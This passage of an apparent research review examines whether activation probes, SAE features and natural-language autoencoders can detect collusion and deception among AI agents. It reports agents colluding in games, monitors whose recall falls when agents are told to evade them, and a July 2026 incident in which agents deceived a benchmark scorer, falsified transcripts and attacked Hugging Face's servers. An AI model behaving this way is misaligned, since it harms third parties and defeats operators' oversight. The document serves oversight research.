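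Better training data fixed most of this for injections. Kale and Vishwanath added clean copies and harmless look-alikes to the training data as negatives. The probes then flagged 17% of the clean copies and 11% of the look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These figures are for applications seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but on some models the probes missed more attacks.

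Mohsin and Rahman used the same remedy when they added refusers to the training data, and it helped much less. A probe that detects injections only has to recognise a piece of text, but the text of an instruction doesn't show whether an agent will obey it. The refusers were also given a note telling them to refuse, which gave the probe another text to recognise.

### Checks for future monitors

Mohsin and Rahman turn their tests into a protocol for any collusion monitor, including one that reads only text. Under this protocol, researchers score every attempt before its outcome is known, and include agents that received the instruction and refused. They then delete the instruction and test again, and compare agents that made different decisions under the same prompt. Testing agents with a goal trained into their weights shows whether the monitor works without any instruction.

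The protocol also includes two baselines: a classifier that sees only message lengths and similar details, and the best available reader of the public positions. Researchers should report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with enough harmless episodes to measure those rates, and calibrate on new wordings and new tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on the committees and applied it to the code reviews, the false-alarm rate was 2.5%. In the other direction, from code reviews to committees, it was 4.0%.

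Most of these checks take little work. Creating agents that refuse requires only one more sentence in the prompt. But that sentence is also the weak point of the comparison, so the free-choice episodes are more informative, even though the researcher can't control how many agents refuse. One person wrote all the scenarios and wordings in both tasks, so episodes written by another group would be a useful test of both the protocol and the probes.

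### When detecting a hidden instruction is useful

A monitor that detects instructions can still be useful if the operator has no other way to see them. Mohsin and Rahman name three such cases: someone has taken over an agent, planted an instruction in its input, or given it a goal through fine-tuning. Their live alarm caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It usually fired in the round when the instruction arrived, so the operator has time to step in before the vote.

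For a planted instruction, the defence is weaker than it sounds, because an operator who can read the activations can usually read the prompts too. The probe beat a word-frequency classifier that read the prompts and private messages, by 86% to 49% of committee attempts, but the LLM judges in these experiments read only the public conversation. A capable model that read the prompts would be a more relevant comparison, and it should easily find an instruction that openly says to steer a committee without being noticed.

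The probe is more clearly useful where the text is unavailable or doesn't help. A company might share probe scores with an auditor but keep its customers' prompts confidential. For a goal acquired in fine-tuning, there is no text to search. The hard-negative probe ranked such agents almost perfectly, but its false-alarm rate of 21–28% would make it unusable until someone recalibrated it on harmless runs of the fine-tuned model. This argument for the probe also doesn't extend to collusion that nobody instructed, where the same probe did no better than chance on the one dataset tested.

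Mohsin and Rahman found that when agents know they are being monitored, colluders still largely rank above honest agents, but fewer of them exceed a threshold fixed in advance. They report the same pattern from earlier work by Das and colleagues (2026).

The harm from a false alarm on a refuser depends on how the operator responds. If the operator only searches for the source of a planted instruction, flagging a refuser is as useful as flagging a colluder. If the operator shuts down every flagged agent, an attacker could disable honest agents just by sending them an instruction they would refuse. To avoid that, the operator needs to know which agents obeyed. The best decision probe still misses more than half of the committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, so for now the agents' votes, code and other actions are better evidence of whether they obeyed.

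## Experiments with sparse autoencoder features

A probe gives the operator a score but no reason for it, so researchers needed many control experiments to work out what the collusion probes respond to. SAE features have descriptions in words, so an alarm based on them could include a reason, such as "secrecy in interactions". The features could also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to label. So far, experiments with agents that play games against each other have produced more evidence that features can reveal such behaviour than that they can explain alarms. None of these experiments tests whether the agents' own SAE features detect collusion, and there may be no published experiment that does.

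### Features of the agent and features of its text

Researchers build two kinds of monitors from sparse autoencoders. One records the acting agent's activations and decomposes them into features. The other gives the transcript to a separate model and decomposes that model's activations, so the features label the text. For example, they might label one passage as an ultimatum and another as an apology.

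Tagging is a form of transcript monitoring, like A-Trust, so it can't distinguish between two reviewers who write the same approval when only one has secretly agreed to overlook a flaw. But one SAE can serve a group that mixes several models, including closed ones, whereas reading the agents' own features requires an SAE for each model.

### How many features look suspicious by chance

For both monitors, someone has to choose which features to watch, usually by comparing average activations. Suppose an operator has 20 colluding runs, 20 honest ones and an SAE with 65,000 features. One feature averages 0.9 in the colluding runs and 0.4 in the honest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The standard error of the difference is

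$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.158$$

The difference of 0.5 is about 3.2 standard errors, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.003. This would be strong evidence if the operator had chosen the feature in advance, but the operator searched 65,000 features. Even if none of them were related to collusion, about 200 would show a difference at least this large in either direction.

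| Highest p-value accepted | Difference in averages needed | Features expected to pass by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 3,250 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | About 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.56 | 65 |
| 0.0000008 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

If 300 features pass at a difference of 0.50, roughly two-thirds of them are probably false discoveries. Correlation between features does not change the expected number of false discoveries, but it makes them occur in clusters. For example, a dozen features that respond to hospitals might all pass because more of the colluding runs happened to take place in one.

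The strictest threshold removes nearly all false discoveries, but also many real features with moderate effects. The operator can instead pick the 20 best features from these runs and test only those on new runs from other scenarios. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about one useless feature would then pass by chance. A feature that passes may still respond to something other than the decision to collude. If agents that were told to collude but refused average 0.88 on the feature, it probably responds to the instruction rather than the decision to follow it.

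### Tags on games of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tagged the text of agents playing Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate over territory and sometimes betray each other. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. The agent's reward depended mainly on the territory it gained or lost, but it also earned 0.02 for every message it sent in a movement phase. Two training runs, only one of which improved the agent's play, produced 6,400 game records. The main analysis uses 900 records from the successful run.

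Yan and colleagues ran these records through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used an SAE with about 262,000 features on its layer 31. They kept up to 100 of the most active features for each token and ignored text the agent had not written. For each game, they summarised a feature in four ways (whether it was active at all, its maximum, its mean and its sum) and used two measures of how each summary changed with the training step. An LLM then described the high-scoring features, rated how interesting they were, and grouped similar ones into "meta-features".

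This search covers about 2.1 million combinations of feature and score. If none of them were related to training, about 2,100 would have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. This estimate is rough because the eight scores overlap and many features may never activate. The 900 games also come from only 25 training steps, and games from the same step use the same version of the agent. With only one successful run, a chance change in that run looks the same as a change that training reliably causes.

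Over the run, the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona with royal titles, negotiated in languages such as French and Italian, and proposed alliances against a common enemy. It also made tool errors less often.

The features also pointed to a behaviour more relevant to misalignment. The agent sent duplicate messages, which the reward for messages encouraged. While checking this by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Keyword searches confirmed both patterns. Nobody had labelled this behaviour beforehand, so it is an example of discovery, although people still had to inspect the games.

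### Which Diplomacy features passed validation

To validate the descriptions, Yan and colleagues showed three LLM judges one passage from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which came later. The judges answered both with and without a feature's description. Accuracy improved significantly for 26 of 29 meta-features and 9 of 20 individual features, but for only 3 of 14 hypotheses that an LLM had produced by summarising the games.

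This test is easier than it sounds because one of the passages came from a place where the feature was active. If the description says royal titles become more common, the judge only has to find the passage with royal titles. Success shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the behaviour changed during training. When both passages were random, the average gain for individual features was similar, at 7 percentage points instead of 8. Yan and colleagues don't report the gain on random passages for the meta-features.

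They then gave the same kind of task to 32 volunteers. The table shows the results for the 12 meta-features in this study.

| Behaviour described | Correct answers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres of control | 100% | +52 |
| Imperial role-play | 83% | +35 |
| Ultimatums | 80% | +32 |
| Coalition building | 75% | +27 |
| Game-theoretic reasoning | 71% | +23 |
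| Assertions of military strength | 62% | +15 |
| Machiavellian self-reflection | 60% | +12 |
| Reciprocal exchange | 46% | −2 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | 33% | −15 |
| Corrupted text | 29% | −19 |
| Tool and environment errors | 25% | −23 |
| Foreign languages | 20% | −28 |

Five of the 12 descriptions made people less accurate. The one about foreign languages had raised the LLM judges' accuracy by 34 points, but several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign text. Only one of the six summariser hypotheses in this study helped. The hypothesis closest to inter-agent misalignment was that the agent increasingly used diplomatic messages to hide planned attacks, and it lowered accuracy by 23 points.

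These percentages are very uncertain because the volunteers gave only 277 answers. If half of those came with a description, each description received about eight answers. The changes also all seem to be measured from the same 48% baseline, so a description tested on easy pairs would look helpful even if people ignored it.

Yan and colleagues also added ten of the descriptions to an untrained agent's prompt, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006, but their averages and standard deviations give about 0.05 for the ten games per condition they describe. The reported value would fit 20 games per condition.

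### Impostors and crewmates in Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) did use the agents' own activations. Its agents play a game in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. Each impostor's prompt names the other, so the two form a coalition with a shared goal. This makes the experiment the closest of these to a test of collusion, but the detectors score each player separately and don't measure coordination. The rules also allow the impostors to deceive, so their deception is not misalignment in the usual sense.

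The researchers trained a linear probe for Phi-4 on statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and applied it to the game. GPT-4o-mini labelled the players' actions. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 for lying (false statements) and 0.99 for deception, which also includes misleading actions and true statements meant to mislead. Each player's prompt states its role, and the deception labels largely coincide with the impostor role, so the probe could score well by detecting the role. Its lower score for lying fits this explanation, since impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The probe also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

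Golechha and Garriga-Alonso switched to Llama-3.3-70B for their experiments with SAE features. They chose ten features that best separated honest from dishonest answers to factual questions, then tested how well each one separated impostors from crewmates.

| Feature label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
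| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant's inability to deceive or think like a human | 0.526 |
| Four features about factual information, transparency, humility and encouraging honesty | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The labels are a poor guide to which features work. A feature that never activated would get an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because every comparison would be a tie. The last feature, whose label sounds highly relevant, usually ranks crewmates above impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to analysing deception rather than carrying it out, which fits a game where crewmates spend meetings discussing who is lying. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.818, but an operator would need examples from the game to know to reverse it.

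An alarm based on even the best feature, the one for honesty, would be hard for an operator to interpret. The paper doesn't state whether impostors or crewmates activate this feature more. An impostor might activate it less because it is being dishonest, or more because it is trying to appear honest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have since built a test set that separates lying from playing the impostor. It contains 6,464 statements from Among Us meetings, with truths and falsehoods from both impostors and crewmates. Because crewmates rarely lie, the researchers produced all 1,616 crewmate falsehoods by asking the models to replay the situation and make a specific false claim. A detector that responds to the speaker's role instead of to lying would flag the truthful impostors and miss the lying crewmates. However, the set leaves out statements that mislead without being false. Milkowski and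 Weninger found in *Lies We Can See* (2026) that models playing Among Us deceive mostly by equivocating, so the set excludes much of the deception in ordinary games.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to make the impostors more honest by changing the activations along the best features. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the model incoherent. In one example, it repeated that it should be honest but never chose a valid move. So although the features helped detect impostors, they weren't useful for controlling them. The features may still contribute to deception, since a large enough change along almost any direction can damage a model's text.

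### Deception features that stay inactive during lies

In Among Us, the players write out their plans before they act, which produces plenty of text about deception for a feature to respond to. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a lie that need not mention deception. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model receives a scripted record of five rounds and the start of a sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader, and another player asks it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The prompt includes an instruction to play ruthlessly and a statement that nobody can detect lies.

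All 38 models lied at least once in 2 to 30 trials each. The other players are fixed text, so this tests a single model in a social setting, without interaction between agents.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at features of Gemma 2 with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most of these features stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The paper gives no activation rates for honest speeches, so it is unclear whether this feature detects the lie or just the secret role.

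The deception features probably did not activate because a label only summarises the passages that activate a feature most, so "deception and betrayal" may describe stories about betrayal. A candidate who falsely claims to be a Liberal writes a speech about trust and open government, which contains no such story.

Steering also failed when DeLeeuw and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.3-70B. They turned more than 100 deception-related features down or up, and the model kept lying about its role. Steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could suppress a topic. Unlike Ustaomeroglu and Qu, though, they chose features by their labels and did not first test whether those features contributed to the behaviour.

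### Useful information behind unhelpful labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues got clearer results when they ignored the labels. They used 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading from a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B, and compared every feature's average activation when the model made the trade with its average when the model refused. The two kinds of response formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

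This is weak evidence about deception because the features with the largest differences include "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that carries out a trade contains trading code, and a refusal doesn't, so these features could separate the groups without detecting any intention. There was also no test on new scenarios.

No paper from 2026 seems to reply directly to *The Secret Agenda*, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) helps to explain its results. It compares classifiers trained on Gemma 2 27B's ordinary activations with classifiers trained on its SAE features, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The feature classifiers usually did as well or slightly worse, but they did better in some tests that mixed lying with pressure to cause harm. The SAE therefore kept most of the information about deception, and a classifier could use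 it even if no single feature's label described it. But a classifier that combines thousands of features largely loses the readable explanations that made features attractive.

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* comes closer to finding a short list of features. It compares responses in which a model, trained to hide something for auditing exercises, conceals it with responses in which the model confesses. The 43 features differed consistently, but only when the averages excluded the prompt. Some differences came from the hidden training, and others were ordinary language patterns that the training had strengthened. The analysis used one layer and did not intervene on the features, so it doesn't show that any of them causes concealment. Denials and confessions also use different words, which is the same problem as with trades and refusals.

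### Describing an activation in whole sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids choosing among fixed labels. One model, the verbaliser, reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ in English. A second model, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat{h}(z)$. Training the pair minimises

$$1 - \cos\left(h, \hat{h}(z)\right)$$

so a good description is one from which the reconstructor can recover the activation's direction. Nothing in this objective compares the description with a false alternative.

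In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one released natural language autoencoder (NLA) on identification and discrimination. Identification means matching a description to the right activation among activations from other conversations. Discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one that differs in a single claim. In place of a human monitor, he used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, then chose the description whose vector was closest to the real activation.

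The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. Against descriptions with one false claim, it won 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. That test has only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 73%. Rewording a description without changing its meaning hardly changed the results, so it is unlikely that the two models had developed a private code.

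Two possible descriptions of a reviewer are "considering a code change and has agreed to overlook its flaw" and "considering a code change and has refused to overlook its flaw". Both identify the conversation well, but the operator needs to know which one is true. If the reconstructor turns them into nearly the same vector, training barely penalises the verbaliser for producing the wrong one. A monitor based on the verbaliser could then report fluently that an agent had joined a conspiracy when it had refused.

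Human readers would probably do worse than the reconstructor, because they can't compare a description with the original activation. But Denamganaï tested only false claims about facts that the conversation settles, because nobody can check a claim about what a model intends just by reading the transcript. An operator would most want to read activations to check claims about intent. Denamganaï also assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true, so errors in those descriptions could make discrimination look worse than it is.

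As a remedy, Denamganaï proposes adding false alternatives to the training objective. If $L(c, z)$ measures how well an account $c$ fits the description $z$, $c_0$ is a true account and the other $c_k$ are false, the extra term could take the form

$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma - L(c_0, z) + \max_k L(c_k, z)\right)$$

It is zero only when the true account beats every false one by at least the margin $\gamma$. For collusion, the false accounts would need to include an agent that received the same instruction and made the opposite choice.

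An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about an activation. An operator could ask it whether the reviewer has agreed to hide the flaw. A test of the oracle should check whether it can distinguish agents that agreed from agents that refused in otherwise similar conversations, because it could correctly report that both are discussing a code review without being able to detect collusion.

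## Collusion that nobody instructed, in experiments and in real incidents

Agents can also collude without being told to, because it helps them reach a goal. Rose and colleagues cite Fish and colleagues (2024), whose pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level with no instruction to cooperate, and Mathew and colleagues (2024), who found that badly specified training rewards can lead agents to hide messages in ordinary text. A monitor trained on instructed colluders would have to recognise such agents even though nobody has put a secret text into their context. Apart from the test with a fine-tuned goal, which also started from instructed colluders, the direct evidence is two small experiments by Rose and colleagues and a brief result from Mohsin and Rahman.

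### Two environments without a collusion instruction

Rose and colleagues' first test, Verdict, reuses an environment by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents must each accept or reject the other's work over ten rounds. A bug in the character count stops them from sending each other enough information to check the work properly. Some agents accept it anyway, and Rose and colleagues seem to count this as collusion. The incentive is presumably that mutual approval lets both agents finish, while an honest rejection helps neither. In 48 runs with Qwen3, at least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds.

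The second test, Exploit-Share, imitates part of an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents cooperated over a message board. Four agents work at the same time, and some of them find a request for help on a shared board. An agent colludes if it posts a solution there. This behaviour was very rare in open-weight models. Rose and colleagues got it from GPT-OSS-120B, but at least two agents read the request in only 153 of 1,152 runs, and only four agents posted a solution in those 153 runs.

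All the detectors came from the NARCBench committee discussions of Qwen3-32B, with no retraining. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Statistic | Verdict (Qwen3) | Exploit-Share (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On Verdict, the three statistics that use only probe scores are at chance. Peak Suspicion should rise whichever of the two agents colludes, so its value of 0.49 suggests that the direction learned from instructed colluders does not pick up the collusion here. Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment use the whole activation vectors, so they can detect differences that the probe's direction misses. However, Rose and colleagues do not explain how they applied Sorted Concatenation's classifier, which was trained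 on the vectors of four agents, to a group of two.

The size of the signal is also uncertain. If the 480 rounds were independent, an AUROC near chance would have a standard error of about 0.026, and luck would be very unlikely to produce 0.73. But the rounds come from only 48 runs, and an agent that accepts unchecked work in one round may well do so in the next. If all ten rounds of each run had the same outcome, the standard error would be about 0.084, which would still put 0.73 at 2.7 standard errors above chance, but 0.64 at only 1.6.

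The Exploit-Share column is too noisy to support any conclusion. With four positive cases, the AUROC of a useless statistic has a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the best of five independent useless statistics would average about 0.67. The probe also came from a different model, Qwen3-32B, whose vectors have 5,120 coordinates. GPT-OSS vectors have only 2,880, so Rose and colleagues dropped the extra coordinates from the probe's direction. Since the coordinates of the two models do not correspond, the shortened direction has no clear meaning in GPT-OSS. Activation Alignment avoids this problem because it compares the agents only with each other, but it was tested on the same four positive cases. Rose and colleagues call the experiment exploratory.

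### Did the agents in Verdict collude at all?

Rose and colleagues define collusion as involving at least two agents that have communicated, but a round in Verdict counts as positive even if only one agent colludes. An agent that approves work it could not check, while its partner judges properly, may be lenient or careless rather than part of a coalition. Rose and colleagues say further analysis is needed to determine whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement.

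This makes the chance-level results hard to interpret. The probe may have missed a secret understanding between the agents, or the agents may merely have approved the work without checking it carefully, in which case they had no hidden goal and a probe for secret collusion should not have flagged them.

One result from Verdict is ambiguous in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications of their verdicts and their later reflections, and found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 positive rounds. Either the agents colluded without writing about it, or most of them did not collude.

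The figure also does not show that a transcript monitor would fail. The acceptance appears in the transcript, so an operator who knew about the character limit could flag every approval of work that was too long to send, without a model or a probe. Rose and colleagues did not report how well a text classifier does on Verdict, which would be the natural baseline.

The 0.73 may also partly reflect the outcome, because Rose and colleagues scored the agents in the reflection phase. If this phase follows the verdict, as its name suggests, each agent's context already contains its decision to accept or reject, and the label depends on that decision.

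### Why a word count did better than a probe

Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. Without retraining, it had an AUROC of 0.50. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discuss the collusion openly in their channel.

This does not necessarily contradict Verdict, where almost no agent put the coordination into words. Rose and colleagues generated new episodes with Qwen3, and a different model or different prompts can change how agents behave in the same environment. The two groups also looked for different things. In Verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the justifications and reflections for explicit reasoning about collusion. A word-count classifier can use any difference in vocabulary, including differences that no reader would take as an admission of collusion, so it might have done well on Verdict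 too.

Both groups trained a probe on instructed colluders and found that its score does not separate uninstructed colluders from honest agents. The 0.73 comes from a classifier that uses much more than the probe's score, and Mohsin and Rahman did not test anything similar.

Their 0.50 also has more than one possible explanation. They report the result in a single sentence and do not say which model wrote the released episodes. Their probe works only on the model it was trained for, so if another model wrote the text, they could only have scored their own model's activations as it read the conversation. Those activations would reflect how their model interpreted the text, not anything the original agents left unsaid. The agents also colluded openly, whereas the probe's training examples all involved agents instructed to go unnoticed. If the probe detects concealment more than coordination,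 it would find little to detect in these episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it remains open whether probes can detect collusion that a model develops by itself. Their live alarm is fast because it responds when the instruction to collude arrives. Its speed on instructed colluders doesn't show how soon it would catch agents that drift into cooperation over many rounds, because those agents never receive such an instruction.

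### The message board of July 2026

The largest documented case of agents coordinating outside sanctioned channels happened during a test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI's separate report drew partly on their work, but they did not see that report before it was published, and their task did not include checking its claims.

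On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. They were supposed to work in isolation. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and that evening one agent set up a message board in a software repository that all the agents could reach and used it to ask for help.

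Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the flag alone would have been enough. Hundreds of agents still spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer.

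The group divided up the work. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but still had conflicts. Some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

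This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July they gained access to its servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. The investigators counted 533 agents as active on the board in this period, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

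Rose and colleagues use the case to argue that collusion should be defined by the harm it does, as judged by the operator or the injured party, rather than by what the agents gain or lose. They say the collusion left no agent worse off, but Wijk and colleagues describe agents that crashed, broke or ended their own runs in experiments for the group. The argument holds either way, because the harm that mattered was to Hugging Face.

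The incident counts as uninstructed because neither OpenAI nor the benchmark called for cooperation, but many participants were only partly uninstructed. An agent that read an assignment from PHASEONE[big] had instructions in its context to join a scheme against the operator. A probe that detects collusion instructions might have responded to the assignment, but it would then probably also have flagged agents that read the assignment and ignored it. Such a probe would have been least likely to catch the founder of the board, which started the scheme without having received any such instructions.

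### What the investigators read

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from the messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They do not list activations among their main sources. They spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. Their data was also missing a small part of the communication.

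The coordination was visible in the agents' text. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Others discussed at length whether to join the attack and how to cheat. In this respect the case is more like the episodes that Shi and colleagues released than like Verdict. A model reading the reasoning as the agents wrote it could probably have raised an alarm on the first evening.

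Transcripts have a weakness too, because agents can tamper with them. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in doing so, and some developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsified entries, all on a small scale. An agent cannot alter its activations by editing a log afterwards. But the agents showed no interest in changing their chains of thought either, so reading those would have exposed the same plans. In every case the investigators saw, the agents aimed to mislead the automatic scorer, not a human overseer. Agents that aimed to mislead people might reveal less in their reasoning, which would make activations more useful.

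Activation probes could also have served as a first filter that needs little compute. Suppose OpenAI had probed 20,000 agents at a 1% false-alarm rate and 700 of them were attackers. A probe that caught 45% of the attackers, the share of committee attempts that the best decision probe catches, would have flagged 315 of them and about 193 other agents, leaving about 500 transcripts to read instead of 20,000. A probe at chance, like those on Verdict, would have flagged about seven attackers among 200 alarms. The filter is useful only if the probe transfers to collusion that nobody instructed, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect that.

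The group statistics have a more basic problem. They combine the scores of agents that the operator knows are working together, but these agents were separate runs with no intended connection. OpenAI had no reason to treat any 1,200 of them as a group until someone discovered the board. The size of the coalition is also a problem, because Deception Split and CA-T compare suspects with everyone else. Once nearly all the active agents on the board had joined the attack, few honest ones remained for comparison. The operator would have needed a baseline from agents that had never seen the board.

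According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents more deeply and establish, among other things, whether different instances of a model colluded, whether an agent would have gone further under other conditions, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. When agents write as openly as these did, investigators can tell from the messages whether they colluded. The messages are weaker evidence of what an agent would have done under other conditions.

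### Access to every agent's activations

An activation monitor for a group of agents needs white-box access to all of them. Besides operators who run their own or open-weight models, Rose and colleagues name two parties with this access: developers and outside evaluators who test a model before release, and companies that sell access to a closed model, which can probe it even though their customers can't.

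A monitor could run in any of these settings, but Rose and colleagues give no example of a deployed one that combines the activations of several agents. For testing before release, they cite earlier work that demonstrated deception probes on single models. Their closest example is a planned integration of HELIOS, their detection framework, into Orbit, a set of tools for evaluating the safety of multi-agent systems before deployment. Mohsin and Rahman do not report any deployed use either.

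Probing only some of the agents leaves large gaps in coverage. If an operator can probe only three of five agents working together, ten of the 26 possible coalitions include at most one agent that the operator can probe. HELIOS allows for this in principle because a sensor can be either a probe or a detector that reads an agent's text, so the operator could probe three agents and run a transcript monitor on the other two. Rose and colleagues list such mixed monitors as future work.

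### A threshold for each model and task

Even with full access, the operator cannot use an existing monitor as is. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe from committees to code reviews, it still ranked the episodes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994), and in the other direction it reached 0.966. But the threshold did not transfer, and false alarms were two and a half to four times the intended rate. The two also reran the NARCBench detectors on the activations that Rose and colleagues released, pooling the six realistic task families. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79–0.85 but caught only 17–23% of the collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

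Setting a new threshold is simple in principle, because it requires only harmless episodes from the new task and no examples of collusion. But the amount of data grows quickly with the number of models and tasks. An operator with three models and five kinds of task needs 15 thresholds. That takes 1,485 episodes at the minimum of 99 per threshold for a 1% rate, or 28,500 at the 1,900 per threshold that Mohsin and Rahman used for a fairly stable estimate. Someone also has to make sure that the episodes are harmless, which is difficult if the agents may already be colluding in ways nobody has noticed.

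Changes in wording require similar care. Mohsin and Rahman got close to their intended false alarm rates by setting the threshold on a wording that the probe had not seen in training. They got 1.0% when they aimed for 1%, and 5.6% when they aimed for 5%. In a deployed system, users and other agents constantly produce new wordings, so the operator would have to keep checking the rate.

A threshold can also become too high. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state, recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, recall fell to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores that affected honest agents too, so false alarms almost disappeared. Lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. An operator could notice such a shift from the drop in false alarms if someone investigates the alarms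 and records which were false.

### The cost of computing and storing activations

Scoring a message takes almost no computation. For Qwen3-32B, a probe at five layers performs 25,600 multiplications, while the model performs about 32 billion for every token it writes. Rose and colleagues trained and evaluated their probes on ordinary processors. Mohsin and Rahman ran their whole study, including the simulated discussions, on two 16 GB graphics cards in about 606 hours of GPU time.

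Extracting the activations can take more work than scoring them. Mohsin and Rahman generated the discussions with one compressed version of each model and extracted the activations with another. An operator who did this in live use would have to process every message twice. The operator could instead build the probe into the software that runs the model, which adds little computation but takes engineering work for each model.

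The operator also has to decide what to store. For a model with activation vectors as long as Qwen3-32B's, the last token of a message at three layers takes up about 31 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so 70,000 messages would need about 2 gigabytes. Storing every token at a single layer would take about 10 gigabytes for a transcript of a million tokens, and 13 terabytes for 1,300 such transcripts. An operator who stores only the final scores avoids nearly all of this storage but cannot apply a better probe to the same activations later.

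Recomputing activations from stored text avoids the need to store them. Mohsin and Rahman released a script for regenerating about 120 gigabytes of activations instead of publishing them. This method works only if the operator has kept the model's weights and the exact text that the model processed. After an incident in which agents tampered with their own records, an investigator would first have to confirm that the operator still had both.

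### Agents from different providers

When several companies supply the agents, they are unlikely to share raw activations from closed models, but each could convert its agent's score into an e-value, as in the betting test, and report that instead. The operator could then average the e-values, and the average is valid even when the scores depend on each other. If three companies report 60, 1 and 0.8, the average is 20.6, which is above the alarm threshold of 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

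Such an average discards most of the information about the group. The operator would also have to trust each company to calibrate its own probe and to report high values honestly, even though a high value is evidence that the company's own product has misbehaved. Rose and colleagues tested only groups in which every agent ran on the same model, and Mohsin and Rahman also used one base model per group.
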